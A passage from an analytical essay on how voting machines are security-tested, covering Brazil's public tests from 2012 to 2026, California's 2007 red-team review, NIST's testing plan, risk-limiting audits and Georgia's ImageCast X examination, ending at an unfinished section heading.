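The court set the terms of the latest edition in its call for participants, *Edital de Chamamento Público nº 10/2025* (TSE, 2025). Any Brazilian aged 18 or over could register, alone or in a group of up to three. At the start of October the court compiled the code and sealed it with digital signatures, and the investigators (the court's word for the attackers) could add their own. Each investigator then had up to five consecutive working days to read the code, using a viewing tool the court supplied. They had to sign an undertaking, could not bring in anything capable of copying the code, and had to keep any notes in the test area.

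Each entrant had to submit at most five plans of attack by 24 October, describing every procedure and listing every item of equipment. A regulating committee approved or refused the plans, and investigators could appeal. The test ran from 1 to 5 December in a room with controlled access and cameras. A separate judging committee assessed the investigators' findings, and those whose findings it accepted were to return in May to repeat the attack on corrected software.

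This calendar favours the attackers in one respect, because the court sealed the code before it saw their plans and so could not quietly fix a fault they had said they would attack.

The call also prohibited, among other things, attacks on the system that adds up the totals, the generation of cryptographic keys, the computers on which the court compiles its software, and the adhesive seals that should reveal whether someone has opened a machine, as well as any change to the source code. Excluding the totals matters less than it seems to, because each machine prints its own result when voting closes. Aranha (2016) lists that printout among the machine's public outputs, so anyone with enough printouts can check the addition.

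The other exclusions matter more. A dishonest programmer at the court could add malicious code before the sealing, and a failed attack under these terms is no evidence that this did not happen. Because the seals were out of scope, a team could show what a device inside the machine would do, but not whether someone could put it there unnoticed. The court did approve tests of attacks by less privileged insiders. One team played a support technician with administrator rights at a regional court and tried, without success, to make the machine accept altered election data with a valid signature.

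The call also defines success narrowly. It defines fraud as an intentional act that changes where votes go, or reveals who cast them, without leaving perceptible traces. An attack that leaves traces counts only as a vulnerability, even if it altered votes. This distinction makes sense if officials would look for the traces and act on them, but the test doesn't examine whether they would.

### Approval in advance

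Unlike real attackers, investigators in the test needed approval for their plans. In 2025 they submitted 109 plans and the regulating committee approved 38, according to the organisers' report, TSE's *Relatório Parcial do Teste Público de Segurança dos Sistemas Eleitorais 2025* (2025). The committee could refuse a plan that was out of scope or unclear, or that might injure people or damage equipment. Some approvals were conditional. TSE's *Lista das inscrições selecionadas e dos planos aprovados pela Comissão Reguladora* (2025) marks three of the four plans from one three-person group as "approved with reservation". Two of those plans later produced findings.

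A written plan lets the court prepare the right equipment, and if the attack works, the same people can use the plan to repeat it exactly after the court has made a repair. The plan also commits both sides in advance to what the attacker is trying to do.

Attackers learn as they go, and what they find one day suggests what to try the next. The court only partly allowed for this. During the test week, investigators altered five of their plans, but the committee rejected both of the new plans they proposed. The expense rules may also have favoured modest ideas, since the court could reclaim travel money from anyone who, through their own fault, failed to carry out a plan.

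How much rejecting 71 plans lowered the test's chance of finding a flaw depends on what those plans would have tried, but the organisers' report lists only the 38 accepted plans. If most of the rejected plans were vague or aimed at excluded systems such as biometric identification, rejecting them lowered that chance little further than the test's stated scope already had. Following NIST's advice to record every attack that testers thought of but did not try would settle the question with almost no extra work.

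### The order of the votes, 2012

The 2012 terms were tighter. Aranha recalled that investigators could attack only the voting machine and could not use pen and paper. His team of four from the University of Brasília found a flaw that let an outsider work out how people had voted, and reported it in *Software Vulnerabilities in the Brazilian Voting Machine* (Aranha, Karam and colleagues).

The machine keeps a file with a copy of every vote. If the votes were stored in the order people cast them, anyone who had noted the order of the voters could match names to votes, so the software puts each vote in a shuffled position. Like most programs, it shuffled with a pseudo-random generator, a formula that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so anyone who knows the formula and the seed can undo the shuffle.

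The team searched the source code for "rand" and found the line that set the seed, `srand(time(NULL))`, which takes the seed from the clock in whole seconds. A day has only 86,400 seconds, so someone who didn't know when the machine had set the seed could still try every possibility on an ordinary computer. With the right seed, they could rerun the shuffle and put the votes back in order. The machine's log recorded when each vote was cast, so anyone who knew when a particular person had voted could pick out that person's vote. The file of votes and the log were both public outputs, so the attacker wouldn't have needed to touch a machine.

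Access to the source code made this flaw very easy to find. A team that could only press the machine's buttons would probably have missed it. The ban on pen and paper made no difference because the mistake was a single line of code, but it might well have mattered for a flaw that took pages of notes and calculations to expose.

The court later replaced the clock with the operating system's source of random numbers. Aranha put the word "fixed" in quotation marks because he thought the court should get rid of the file. He listed other weaknesses from 2012, including cryptographic keys that many machines shared and that the court stored insecurely.

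### Control of the software, 2017

Five years later, testers again used encryption keys to get in. Aranha, Barbosa and colleagues, a team of five from four universities and a company, found that the keys were written directly into the source code and were the same for every machine. With these keys, the team could read everything on the memory cards that install the voting software. The machine is supposed to check a digital signature on each piece of software to detect changes, but two shared libraries (files of code that several programs use) had no signature. The team added its own code to those libraries, which made complete control of the machine possible.

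*The return of software vulnerabilities in the Brazilian voting machine* describes an attack that compromised both ballot secrecy and the integrity of the software. The team believed that nobody had previously exploited an official large-scale voting system so deeply in "severely restricted tests".

The volume of code was an obstacle. *Urna Eletrônica*, a set of slides about the test by Lüders, Aranha and colleagues (2017), puts it at tens of millions of lines, including a customised version of the Linux operating system. To read just ten million lines within the 2025 limit of five working days, or about 40 hours, an investigator would have to read about 70 a second. Investigators can study much of Linux at home because it is public, but not the court's changes to it. They therefore have to guess where the mistakes are, which takes experience to do well.

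The 2017 result also shows that small weaknesses can add up. The team's attack relied on both reading the installation cards, which doesn't change a vote by itself, and an unsigned library, which is harmless unless someone can access it.

### Later tests and the court's account of them

In 2019 the investigators could also attack the computer that prepares the machines' software. Sousa, Peixinho and Wanner report in *Subversão de contêiner criptográfico e alteração de dados na urna eletrônica brasileira* that a Federal Police team of three broke into an encrypted container on that computer and recovered private keys, but did not compromise votes or ballot secrecy. Although the police work for the state, they evidently tested the court's system seriously.

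vLex's *Relatório final após testes de segurança sugere mais publicidade aos boletins* reported that, after the 2021 edition, the court stressed that no investigator had breached the system far enough to compromise secrecy or change a result. TSE's *Respostas técnicas do Tribunal Superior Eleitoral ao Ofício MD nº. 007/2022* (2022) records that the armed forces' representative on a transparency committee raised the inclusion of a newer machine, the UE2020, with the court, which suggests that the 2021 edition left it out. The 2025 edition covered only the UE2022. A result for one model applies to another only as far as they share hardware and software.

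In 2023, 33 investigators carried out 35 test plans after seeing the source code of all the voting systems. Itabira Online reported that the judging committee selected five inconsistencies for repair, including an unexpected error message at startup. None of the attacks weakened the integrity or secrecy of the vote.

The electoral court's best argument for its procedure is that it uses the tests to repair the system before an election, and brings back the people who found each fault to try again. This is better than relying on the owner's assurances. Marcos Simplicio, a University of São Paulo professor who contributes to the tests, explained the procedure in Jornal da USP's *Segunda fase de testes das urnas eletrônicas reforça segurança do sistema* (2024), which describes the aim as the greatest security possible, since no system is 100% secure. According to Gazeta's *TCU conclui pela terceira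 vez que urna eletrônica é segura*, the federal audit court has also concluded that the voting system is secure, and its rapporteur praised the tests. But the audit examined how the electoral court manages risk, so it is weak evidence about how well the machine would withstand an attack.

### The 2025 test and the 2026 confirmation

Twenty-six investigators came to the court in December 2025. They carried out 29 of the 38 approved test plans, ten of them only in part, and reported six suspected findings. The judging committee had nine members: a judge from the court, three academics and one representative each from the federal prosecutors, the bar association, the Federal Police, the audit court and the Brazilian Computer Society. The committee recommended in TSE's *Relatório Parcial da Comissão Avaliadora* (2025) that investigators return to check three faults.

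One fault was in the software that prepares the machines. It hides protected folders from ordinary users, but an investigator found that he could list a folder's files by typing its name without the usual backslash. He couldn't change the files. Another fault made JE-Connect, the kit that officials use to transmit results, unusable if someone opened the log window twice and closed it with the Escape key. The committee didn't consider this a security vulnerability in the usual sense.

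The two committees disagreed about the third. In an attack known as ZipSlip, a compressed file carries instructions to unpack its contents somewhere they don't belong. The court's software checked for the most common way of doing this but missed a simple alternative. The judging committee called this a real security failure, although the investigator hadn't got past the earlier barriers protecting the software. The regulating committee disagreed because those barriers had held. It also refused to remove them for the confirmation session, saying the software would then behave differently from the real system, and proposed to check the repair by reading the code.

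The regulating committee is right that the fault didn't endanger the count on its own. But the 2017 team got in by combining weaknesses, and a fault behind the first barrier could help an attacker who gets past it. Testing the inner layer separately is a reasonable way to find such faults, as long as nobody reports the result as a break of the whole system. The disagreement also reflects well on the judging committee, which was willing to contradict the organisers in public.

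The same committee was less careful about the attacks that found nothing. It counted 31 plans as carried out without findings, but the organisers' report lists six of them as not carried out, by the investigators' own choice. One of the six was a plan to recognise which keys a voter presses from the sound of the keypad, with more than 90% accuracy. The investigator behind the only other plan to listen to the keypad didn't turn up. The 2025 test therefore provides no evidence that the machine resists this attack on ballot secrecy.

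The investigators returned for three days of tests starting on 13 May 2026, before the first round of voting, scheduled for 4 October. Diario de Pernambuco's *TSE faz novos testes de segurança nas urnas eletrônicas* (2026) covered the opening day, before there were any test results. The court said in that article that the specialists had found "no relevant inconsistencies" in December. The judging committee had concluded that the findings did not compromise the vote, but it had also called flaws like the one in the folder window "relevant" gaps because they help an attacker prepare.

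### Whether looser terms led to more findings

The terms and findings of six editions compare as follows.

| Edition | Terms | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Source code; voting machine only; no pen and paper | Votes could be put back in order; shared, badly stored keys |
| 2017 | Source code; "severely restricted", by the team's account | Team inserted its own code; secrecy and software integrity compromised |
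| 2019 | Scope included the computer that prepares the software | Private keys recovered; votes and secrecy intact |
| 2021 | Apparently without the UE2020 model | No breach of secrecy or results, by the court's account |
| 2023 | Source code of all voting systems; six days; 35 plans carried out | Five inconsistencies for repair |
| 2025 | Brazilian adults; up to five days with the code and five of testing; own equipment on request; notes stay in the test area; 38 of 109 plans approved | Three faults for repair, none affecting votes |

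The two most serious findings came from early tests that the attackers considered severely restricted. Later tests had looser terms and more attackers. By comparison, Hackread's *Hackers can change election result using flaws in Electronic Voting Machines* reported only eight approved plans in what was apparently the 2016 edition. Looser terms and more attackers therefore do not seem to be enough to produce serious findings.

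Widening the scope of the tests seems to have produced more findings, though less serious ones. All three faults sent for repair in 2025 were in the systems that prepare the machines or handle their results, which the 2012 investigators could not attack.

The most favourable explanation for the decline is that the court successfully fixed the faults that were easiest to find, and those that remain are harder to exploit. The record gives this some support, but the trouble with keys in 2017 shows that a weakness can survive, or return, after investigators have pointed it out.

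Differences between the teams could explain just as much. Aranha was on both of the teams that did the most damage, and by 2017 he already knew what mistakes the court had made before. In 2025, 149 people registered, but two dozen beginners may be less likely to find a subtle flaw than one experienced team. The machine's hardware and software also changed between editions, so testers examined a somewhat different system each time.

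Lack of time during the test week seems a less likely explanation for the 2025 results, since nobody asked for an extension. More days with the source code might still have led to better plans.

Eight tests are too few to tell these explanations apart, especially when so much changed between them. The court could learn more by planting a few flaws like those of 2012 and 2017 in a copy of the code and counting how many teams find them under the current terms. That would give it a direct estimate of the detection probability, which it now has to guess.

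## California's full-access review of 2007 and the federal standard that followed

In 2007 California gave outside researchers the voting machines, source code, manuals and permission to act as dishonest insiders, which was much of what the Indian engineers would ask for ten years later. The researchers broke all three voting systems they tested. The manufacturers complained that the researchers had too much access, whereas critics of security tests usually say the attackers had too little.

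### Who tested what, and on what terms

Debra Bowen, who ran California's elections as secretary of state, ordered a "top-to-bottom review" of voting systems that the state had already certified, and hired the University of California to carry it out. Matt Bishop, a computer scientist at its Davis campus, oversaw the red teams and managed the project with David Wagner of Berkeley. The Sacramento Bee put the cost at $1.8 million. Blaze, who led one of the teams, wrote in *California voting systems code review now released* (2007) that the work took 42 researchers about two months.

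The three systems came from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Each included a touchscreen voting machine, a paper-ballot scanner and the central software that prepares an election and adds up the results. Together they served 9 million of the state's 15.7 million registered voters, according to UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB’s Security Group led by professors Kemmerer and Vigna find potentially serious*.

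A red team attacked each system's equipment, a second team read its source code, and a third studied its manuals and the reports of earlier certification tests. The source-code team for Sequoia worked in a locked room in Berkeley without any voting machines. The red team had the machines in Sacramento but specialised in attacking them rather than reading code. Blaze recalls that the two teams collaborated closely.

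According to the California Secretary of State's page on the review, Bowen's office published draft criteria in March 2007 and received comments from counties and all three makers. Bishop wrote the red teams' rules in May, before testing began. The test was therefore open and its terms were set in advance, although the makers evidently never accepted them as fair.

*Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System*, the red team's report by Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues, quotes those rules. Under them, an attacker could be an insider with access to every part of the system, or an outsider, such as a voter, poll worker or observer, with restricted physical access. Either might know every detail of the system, including its source code. A compromise was any tampering or error that could make the system record, count or report votes wrongly, or that could alter critical data such as its audit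 records.

The most disputed term of the review concerned compensating controls, the safeguards that the makers, the state or the counties might have put around the machines. Bishop (2007), in *Overview of Red Team Reports*, explains that the red teams made no assumptions about these safeguards. In 2017, India's Election Commission instead required entrants to assume that its safeguards worked.

The testers were well equipped but short of time. The Sequoia red team worked from 12 June to 10 July. The source-code team received the code on 7 June and had to deliver its report on 20 July. Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review* quotes Bishop's complaint that various documents did not arrive until 13 July, too late for the red teams to use, and that some helpful software never arrived.

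Schneier thought it was lucky that the machines were so bad, because a better system might have survived such a rushed test. A maker could also exploit the schedule by holding back its weakest code for four weeks, and the state might then announce that the system had withstood vigorous testing. Such a delay lowers the detection probability $d$ without changing the published terms.

Bowen closed part of this loophole by penalising a fourth maker, ES&S, for joining late. According to an order by the California Secretary of State, ES&S did not agree to take part until 25 June and supplied the last of the requested items a day later, too late for its system to be tested. Bowen withdrew approval for the system. It went through a source-code review and a red-team test that autumn and won conditional approval in January 2008. A maker could not benefit from a lack of findings by refusing a test,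 but one that merely sent some documents late apparently faced no penalty.

### What the teams found

Bishop concluded that the security mechanisms in all three systems were "inadequate to ensure accuracy and integrity of the election results" (quoted in Princeton CITP's *California Study*). The red teams used ordinary objects to get past the physical protection of every system. They also found ways to change the basic control software of all three voting machines, broke into the central software, and manipulated election records.

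Rubin (2007) reported in *California source code study results* that reviewers of the Diebold system's source code had found design flaws that led directly to weaknesses an attacker could use to affect an election. Techdirt's *Even More Trouble For E-Voting Firms* (2007) quoted a finding from the source-code reports that one skilled person with temporary access to one machine could plausibly mount an attack that spread to every machine in the polling places.

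Bishop and Wagner (2007), in *Risks of E-voting*, described how malicious code could spread from one voting machine to the rest of a county's machines. An attacker infects one machine, perhaps while it stands unattended in a polling place overnight. When officials bring its results to county headquarters, the infection passes to the central computer, which passes it to every other machine at the next election. On some of the systems, a voter could introduce the code in under a minute while voting.

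This weakens any argument that physical custody keeps voting machines secure. Someone rigging an Indian state election would have to alter many machines, but in California altering one might have been enough, so the counties' guards and seals had to protect every machine at all times.

Hart's system had a similar problem. *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System* (Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues, 2007) reports that each component mostly trusted anything that looked like another Hart component. A malicious voter might take over several voting machines, and a malicious poll worker all the equipment in a polling place. Even the tool that officials used to check the machines could be attacked from those machines. The reviewers tested parts of that attack but ran out of time to try it from start to finish.

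The Hart system also failed to protect ballot secrecy. Someone with access to the raw records could reconstruct the order in which people had voted. Aranha's team found essentially the same flaw in Brazil five years later.

On Sequoia's touchscreen machine, the red team bypassed the seals and replaced the control software with its own versions. One of these counted correctly during the test that officials run before an election and changed votes only once real voting began. It could do so because it could recognise when the machine was in its separate test mode. A mock election run in that mode could not have detected the vote changing, however long it lasted.

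*Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007) found no reliable protection against tampering in any of the mechanisms that carried results or updated software. Nearly all the encryption keys were built permanently into the system and were apparently the same in every jurisdiction. Anyone who got hold of similar equipment in another state could therefore have extracted the keys that protected elections in California.

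In October 2006 an engineering firm hired by Alameda County had evaluated Sequoia's system and called it "inherently secure", as Vigna and colleagues recount. The firm had noticed some of the same weaknesses, including the fixed keys, but judged that the county's procedures dealt with them. It was also reassured that the voting machine did not run a publicly available operating system that attackers could study. The red team found that Sequoia's private operating system had made the attack easier to develop, because the machine's simpler memory layout was more predictable.

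Most of the flaws in the three systems were elementary. Bishop and Wagner reported that one maker had used its own name as a permanent password. Blaze wrote that he was struck by the "utter banality" of what his team found, and that he could not explain how any of the systems had passed certification.

On 3 August Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and immediately reapproved them with conditions. Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens could be used for early voting, but on election day each polling place could have only one, to meet the legal requirement for a machine that disabled voters can use. SC Media's *California decertifies four e-voting companies* reported that Hart's machines faced stricter security and auditing rules but no such limit. Most Californians would therefore vote on paper in the February 2008 presidential primary.

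### The objection that the test was unrealistic

The voting machine makers and many county officials said the test conditions bore no relation to an election. Millican (2007) collected their complaints in *Numerous media outlets publish misleading attacks on decision to limit electronic voting*. The head of the county clerks' association compared the test to giving a burglar the keys to your house. Diebold's president objected that Bowen's "team of hackers" had "unfettered access" to the equipment and source code.

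The complaint that the testers had source code was weak. Vigna and colleagues wrote that they could have carried out every attack in their report without it, because they had extracted the program from the machine and analysed it directly. Bishop pointed out that people had sold voting machines on eBay. Even Sequoia Voting Systems (2007), in its response to the review, accepted that a red team should know the system well enough to imitate a patient or well-funded attacker.

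Sequoia's complaint about safeguards was much better. It said the red team had faced no opposing team running the county's usual defences, and proposed an attack on a simulated county with cameras, seals and trained staff in place. Hart InterCivic (2007) similarly asked for a test with a realistic attacker who had to get through every layer of security. It argued that attaching a device to its equipment to cast extra votes would be harder than stealing blank paper ballots.

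Bishop replied that California's 58 counties had at least 58 sets of procedures, and that his teams had neither the time nor the expertise to assess them. The teams had described what an attacker would need to succeed and left others to judge how likely that was. In a radio interview quoted by Millican, Bishop also argued that the machine's own defences should take effect if a procedure fails, and that assuming the procedures never fail puts too much faith in people.

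Sequoia and the red team disagreed about the seals. Sequoia said the equipment had not gone through the usual preparation, which would have included seals, and that nobody can remove a seal undetectably. The red team said it had easily bypassed the protections "as set up by the Sequoia representatives". If the two sides had agreed on the set-up and recorded it before the test, they would have avoided this argument.

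Sequoia also said that some of the attacks required weeks in a laboratory. But an attacker needs the laboratory only to develop the attack, and can do that on a machine bought or borrowed elsewhere. Carrying out the attack on election equipment may take minutes. Limiting access to a county's machines therefore restricts the use of an attack much more than its development.

Blaze thought the source-code reports should settle the matter. He wrote that the red teams had succeeded because the built-in security mechanisms "simply don't work properly", not because the teams had "cheated". This is a good answer to the charge that generous access had created the result, since the access helped the testers find flaws that were already there.

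It doesn't fully answer Sequoia, though, because a county might still keep attackers away from a machine whose own defences don't work. Blaze and colleagues wrote in their report that the practical threat depended heavily on each county's physical controls and procedures. They also warned that Sequoia's seals and procedures seemed to have been designed for much more secure software than it had. After the review, any claim that the system was secure therefore had to rest on those controls and procedures, since nobody could reasonably cite the software as a second line of defence.

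### What the review left open

The researchers studied equipment, not past elections, so they did not establish whether anyone had altered a result in California. Inguva and colleagues declined to say whether the state should use Hart's system, because that also depended on procedures they had not examined.

The source-code reviewers could not rule out sabotage by a manufacturer either. Blaze and colleagues thought their method was particularly unlikely to find a "back door" that a malicious programmer had disguised. They also didn't check whether the code they read was the code that ran on election day. Blaze remarked that there were so many accidental back doors that deliberate ones would have been largely unnecessary.

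Bishop called the results a "lower bound". The team that attacked Diebold's and Hart's equipment believed it was close to finding several other problems when it had to stop and write its reports. The code reviewers had six weeks, so they read only the parts that seemed most critical. At their own estimate of 100 lines an hour, reading all 800,000 lines of Sequoia's code would have taken 8,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for a team of eight, though they wrote that it would have taken them over a year.

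They also stopped looking for flaws of a given type once they had found a few. Their aim was to confirm or refute the claim that the system was secure from tampering, and three variants of a flaw would refute it as well as thirty. This was an efficient way to test the claim, but anyone repairing the system would need a more complete list of flaws.

Blaze and colleagues thought that finding half of a program's problems would be a very good result for a manual review. Suppose a review has a 50% chance of catching each serious flaw, independently of the others. If the program has ten such flaws, the review will find at least one of them 99.9% of the time, so a bad system almost never passes. But on average five flaws will remain after the maker repairs everything the review found. If the program has only one flaw, it will pass half the time. So a clean report on a repaired or well-built system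 is weaker evidence of security than the review's success against a bad system would suggest, which is why Blaze wanted the makers to redesign the systems instead of patching them.

### NIST's plan for open-ended testing

The three systems had all passed federal testing, which Bishop and Wagner said had "repeatedly failed to detect flaws". One reason was that the laboratories mostly checked machines against a list of requirements. When criticized for its fixed encryption keys, Sequoia could truthfully reply that the current standard allowed them. The checks against the standard were also incomplete. Vigna and colleagues found a fully working command interpreter on Sequoia's voting machine, although the 2002 standards prohibited one except under special security provisions.

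The certification process made this worse. *An Experience in Testing the Security of Real-world Electronic Voting Systems*, by Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues, lists Wagner's criticisms: the makers paid the laboratories, the reports were generally secret, and there was no clear way to withdraw certification from a system that later failed. Recertification also took so long that makers were slow to fix known faults.

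In May 2007, while California was preparing its review, NIST published the plan for open-ended vulnerability testing introduced earlier. In an open-ended test, testers can follow their own ideas instead of working through a fixed list. NIST proposed giving them the source code, the design documents, all earlier test reports and a working system they could reconfigure.

The method begins with a brainstorming session in which the testers propose ways to break in but may not yet evaluate them. They write down every idea as a hypothesis, then add known weaknesses from similar systems and any part of the program that earlier tests did not exercise. Next they discard the implausible hypotheses and rank the rest by likely payoff, the damage a flaw could do and the effort of testing it. They test the most promising ones, use the results to form new hypotheses, and repeat.

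They do this first for each component, then for the whole computer system, and finally for the system as officials would use it, including storage, transport, seals and procedures. The final stage is close to the simulated county that Sequoia asked for two months later. The plan also covered insiders, so it would have met the critics' main demand as well as the makers'.

The testers would report the attacks they never tried, the hypotheses they rejected and the flaws that remained. If they marked a remaining flaw as serious, the laboratory would have to fail the system unless it could explain why nobody could exploit the flaw. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the laboratory, whereas in an ordinary dispute the critic has to show that an attack would work in a real election.

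The plan's weak point was how little testing time it allowed. NIST proposed three to five experts for three to six weeks, or 9 to 30 person-weeks. In California, the Sequoia red team had eight members for four weeks, or up to 32 person-weeks, and the source-code team had eight people for another six weeks. Both teams said they had too little time. NIST also allowed the maker to sponsor the test and required testers to report their findings only to the sponsor and the federal Election Assistance Commission, so the public might not have learned of a failure.

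That commission adopted new federal guidelines, VVSG 2.0 (the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines), in February 2021. They mainly list the properties that a voting system must have, and the certification programme sets the testing methods. The guidelines do not require NIST's plan, with its team sizes, recorded hypotheses and grounds for failure.

The SECURE IT Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Susan Collins introduced in 2023, proposed to make penetration testing part of federal certification. This would be an improvement, but its value would depend heavily on the terms. If the law required only "penetration testing", a laboratory could comply with three days of black-box testing, which would probably have missed most of what California found.

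### Software independence and the audit of paper ballots

VVSG 2.0 did adopt the other recurring idea in NIST's plan, software independence, which the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and NIST's John Wack had defined in 2006. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome of an election. The software may still contain flaws, but any flaw that changes the winner must leave evidence that somebody could find.

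The usual way to achieve this is to have voters mark or check paper ballots, a sample of which is then compared with the machine's result. NIST noted that this reduces reliance on the machine and suggested that testers of software-independent systems could spend less effort on commercial components such as the operating system.

Detecting an error is not always enough to correct it. Vigna and colleagues gave the example of a machine that reports 5,400 votes when only 5,000 people voted, which leaves officials unable to tell which votes are false. Rivest and Wack called a system strongly software-independent if officials can also recover the right outcome without rerunning the election. Hand-marked paper ballots can make this possible if officials have kept them safe.

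In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they never find it, they count all the ballots by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome.

Suppose the machines report 60% for Alice and 40% for Bob, and the risk limit is 5%. The auditors start with the number 1. They multiply it by 1.2 each time they draw a ballot for Alice and by 0.8 each time they draw one for Bob. These factors are the candidates' reported shares divided by one half. The auditors return each ballot before drawing the next, and stop when the number reaches 20.

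If the paper ballots match the report, a typical sample of 150 contains 90 for Alice and 60 for Bob. The number is then

$$1.2^{90}\times 0.8^{60}\approx 20.5$$

and the audit can stop. If the election was actually a tie, each draw is equally likely to multiply the number by 1.2 or by 0.8, so on average it stays the same. A number that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't grow on average has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20. If Bob really won, the number tends to shrink and the chance is smaller still. In nearly all such cases the auditors would go on to a full hand count and find that Bob had won.

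The 150 ballots would be enough for either a town or a large state, because the sample size depends on the margin and hardly at all on the number of voters. In a close election, with a reported result of 51% to 49%, the auditors should expect to draw about 15,000. India checks paper slips from five polling stations in each constituency whatever the margin, which can be more than needed in a landslide and too few in a close race.

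Passing the audit supports the claim that Alice won this election. It doesn't show that the machine is secure, because the audit never examines the software. If malicious code moved 1% of the votes to Alice in this example, she would still be the rightful winner and the audit would normally pass. The claim that she won is much narrower than a claim that nobody can tamper with the machine, but it is the one voters most need, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on anyone having thought of every attack.

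The audit is reliable only if officials keep every paper ballot and add no false ones, and if the ballots record what the voters wanted. Vigna and colleagues devised an attack on the second condition, in which the machine changes a vote and prints the changed version for the voter to approve. If the voter objects, the machine allows a correction and stops changing votes for a while. If the voter doesn't check the printout, the paper matches the false electronic record and no audit can detect the change.

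Sequoia said that the paper trail and proper audits would prevent or detect all the red team's attacks, and it rejected the assumption that many voters don't check the printout. Balzarotti and colleagues cited experiments in which voters seldom reviewed it carefully. The evidence seems to favour the red team. The concern that voters won't check the printout also applies to any touchscreen that prints the ballot, including Georgia's. Bowen's limit of one touchscreen per polling place addressed this concern well, since most voters would mark their own paper ballots.

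### Later tests and a request for secrecy

Full access has not become routine in the United States, but outside experts sometimes test newer machines. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined Hart's Verity Vanguard system for Texas in 2025, and students at the Rochester Institute of Technology ran a test with a manufacturer's support.

A maker's support can make a test much better by giving testers equipment and documents that outsiders would struggle to obtain, but it can make the test worse if the maker influences what the testers try or publish. A clean result is stronger evidence when the maker has agreed in writing beforehand not to control either. Students may need longer than specialists to find the same flaw.

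A government can also misuse its control over a test. ProPublica reported in October 2026 that appointees had asked CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to test a voting machine secretly and not tell its maker about any flaws.

There is a reasonable case for telling a maker nothing before a test, so that it can't prepare a specially hardened machine. Withholding the flaws afterwards is much harder to defend. The maker couldn't repair them, so voters would go on using a machine that the government knew to be unsafe. The maker also couldn't challenge a mistaken finding. In California, Sequoia and Hart were able to dispute findings at a public hearing three days after the red-team reports came out. And if only officials knew of a flaw, they could choose when to reveal it, for instance after an election whose result they disliked.

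The public could learn nothing from silence after such a test. California also kept some details confidential, and Bishop and Wagner took care not to publish a "road map" for attackers. But the state's researchers published their main conclusions within weeks, and the makers knew what they had to fix.

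## Georgia's touchscreens under two examinations

Two groups of experts have assessed the ImageCast X, the Dominion Voting Systems touchscreen that Georgians vote on. J. Alex Halderman, who had worked on the 2010 study of India's machine, and Drew Springall of Auburn University attacked a real ImageCast X on behalf of the machine's critics and reported that they could make it change votes. Dominion paid for the other assessment, *Independent Technical Review* (2022), by MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE's staff read Halderman and Springall's report and judged that nobody could feasibly use the attacks to change the outcome of an election. State officials cited this as proof that the machines were secure, although MITRE had assumed that all the attacks worked.

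### The machine and the lawsuit

The ImageCast X is a ballot-marking device built from an ordinary tablet computer and a laser printer. A voter chooses candidates on the screen, prints a paper ballot and feeds it into a separate scanner. The ballot lists the choices in small print and repeats them in a QR code, a square barcode that people can't read. The scanner counts only the QR code. In most of the United States, voters mark their ballots by hand, and ballot-marking devices are for people who need help doing so. Georgia is one of two states that require all in-person voters to use one.

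Halderman (2023) recounts that voters and campaigners filed Curling v. Raffensperger in 2017 over Georgia's previous touchscreens, which kept no paper record. These were Diebold models that California's 2007 review had shown how to infect with vote-stealing software, and Georgia used them until the end of 2019 without repairing the flaws. Judge Amy Totenberg ordered the state to replace them by the beginning of 2020, and it chose another touchscreen. The plaintiffs wanted hand-marked paper ballots, according to 11Alive's *Reports with dueling assessments of Georgia voting machine security made public*, so they continued the suit. In September 2020 the court allowed them to have the new machine tested.

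### Halderman and Springall's test

The court imposed a confidentiality order and continuous video monitoring. The testers received one ImageCast X and one scanner, both set up as they would be for a real Georgia election, along with the cards and passwords that poll workers use. Halderman does not mention receiving source code or a county's central election computer. The testers used the same open-ended approach that NIST had proposed in 2007 and spent about 12 person-weeks, near the bottom of NIST's proposed range of 9 to 30.

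They found flaws in nearly every part of the system that an attacker could reach. The most serious was in the software that loads the details of an election. Before each election, county workers prepare these details on a central computer and carry them to every touchscreen on USB sticks. An attacker who altered the file on the central computer could install malicious software on every touchscreen in the county without going near any of them. The flaw was a ZipSlip, like the one in Brazil's software in 2025. A badly designed system service helped the attacker take full control.

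Other flaws required access to a single machine or card. An update that Georgia installed in October 2020 let someone with brief access to a touchscreen, possibly even a voter in the booth, install software on it. Attackers could forge the smart cards that identify technicians, poll workers and voters. Anyone at the machine could rewrite its logs. All the touchscreens and scanners in a county shared one set of encryption keys for each election, a milder version of the fault in Sequoia's and Brazil's machines.

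If an attacker who controls the touchscreen changes only the QR code, the printed text stays correct, and an audit that reads the text can catch the fraud. If the attacker changes both the code and the text, no audit can catch it, as with the red team's attack on Sequoia's printouts. Only the voter can notice, and few would. University of Georgia researchers who observed voting in November 2020 found that 51% of voters barely glanced at their printed ballots, even when poll workers prompted them to look. In a mock election that Halderman and his students ran on rigged devices, only about 6% of voters reported an error.

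Suppose a candidate leads by 0.5% in a race with 5 million votes, roughly the number Georgians cast for president in 2020. Switching about 12,500 votes would reverse the result. If 6% of the affected voters complained, there would be 750 complaints across Georgia's 2,656 precincts, or about one for every three or four precincts. Officials could not readily distinguish these complaints from ordinary mistakes, and they could not recover the true votes.

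Halderman and Springall submitted their 96-page report on 1 July 2021, and the court kept it sealed for almost two years. In December 2021 the court told the parties to share the report with Dominion, and in February 2022 it let the testers send it to the cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA confirmed the vulnerabilities and in June 2022 published an advisory listing nine of them, which urged states to mitigate the risks "as soon as possible". The court released the report with a few redactions in June 2023, after the plaintiffs, the state, Dominion and CISA had all asked it to.

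By then Dominion had produced a corrected version of the software, and the federal Election Assistance Commission had certified it. Halderman and Springall had no access to the new version, so they couldn't say whether the repairs worked. Certification was not much reassurance, because the commission had certified the old version too and said that none of the reported flaws violated its requirements.

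### MITRE's assessment

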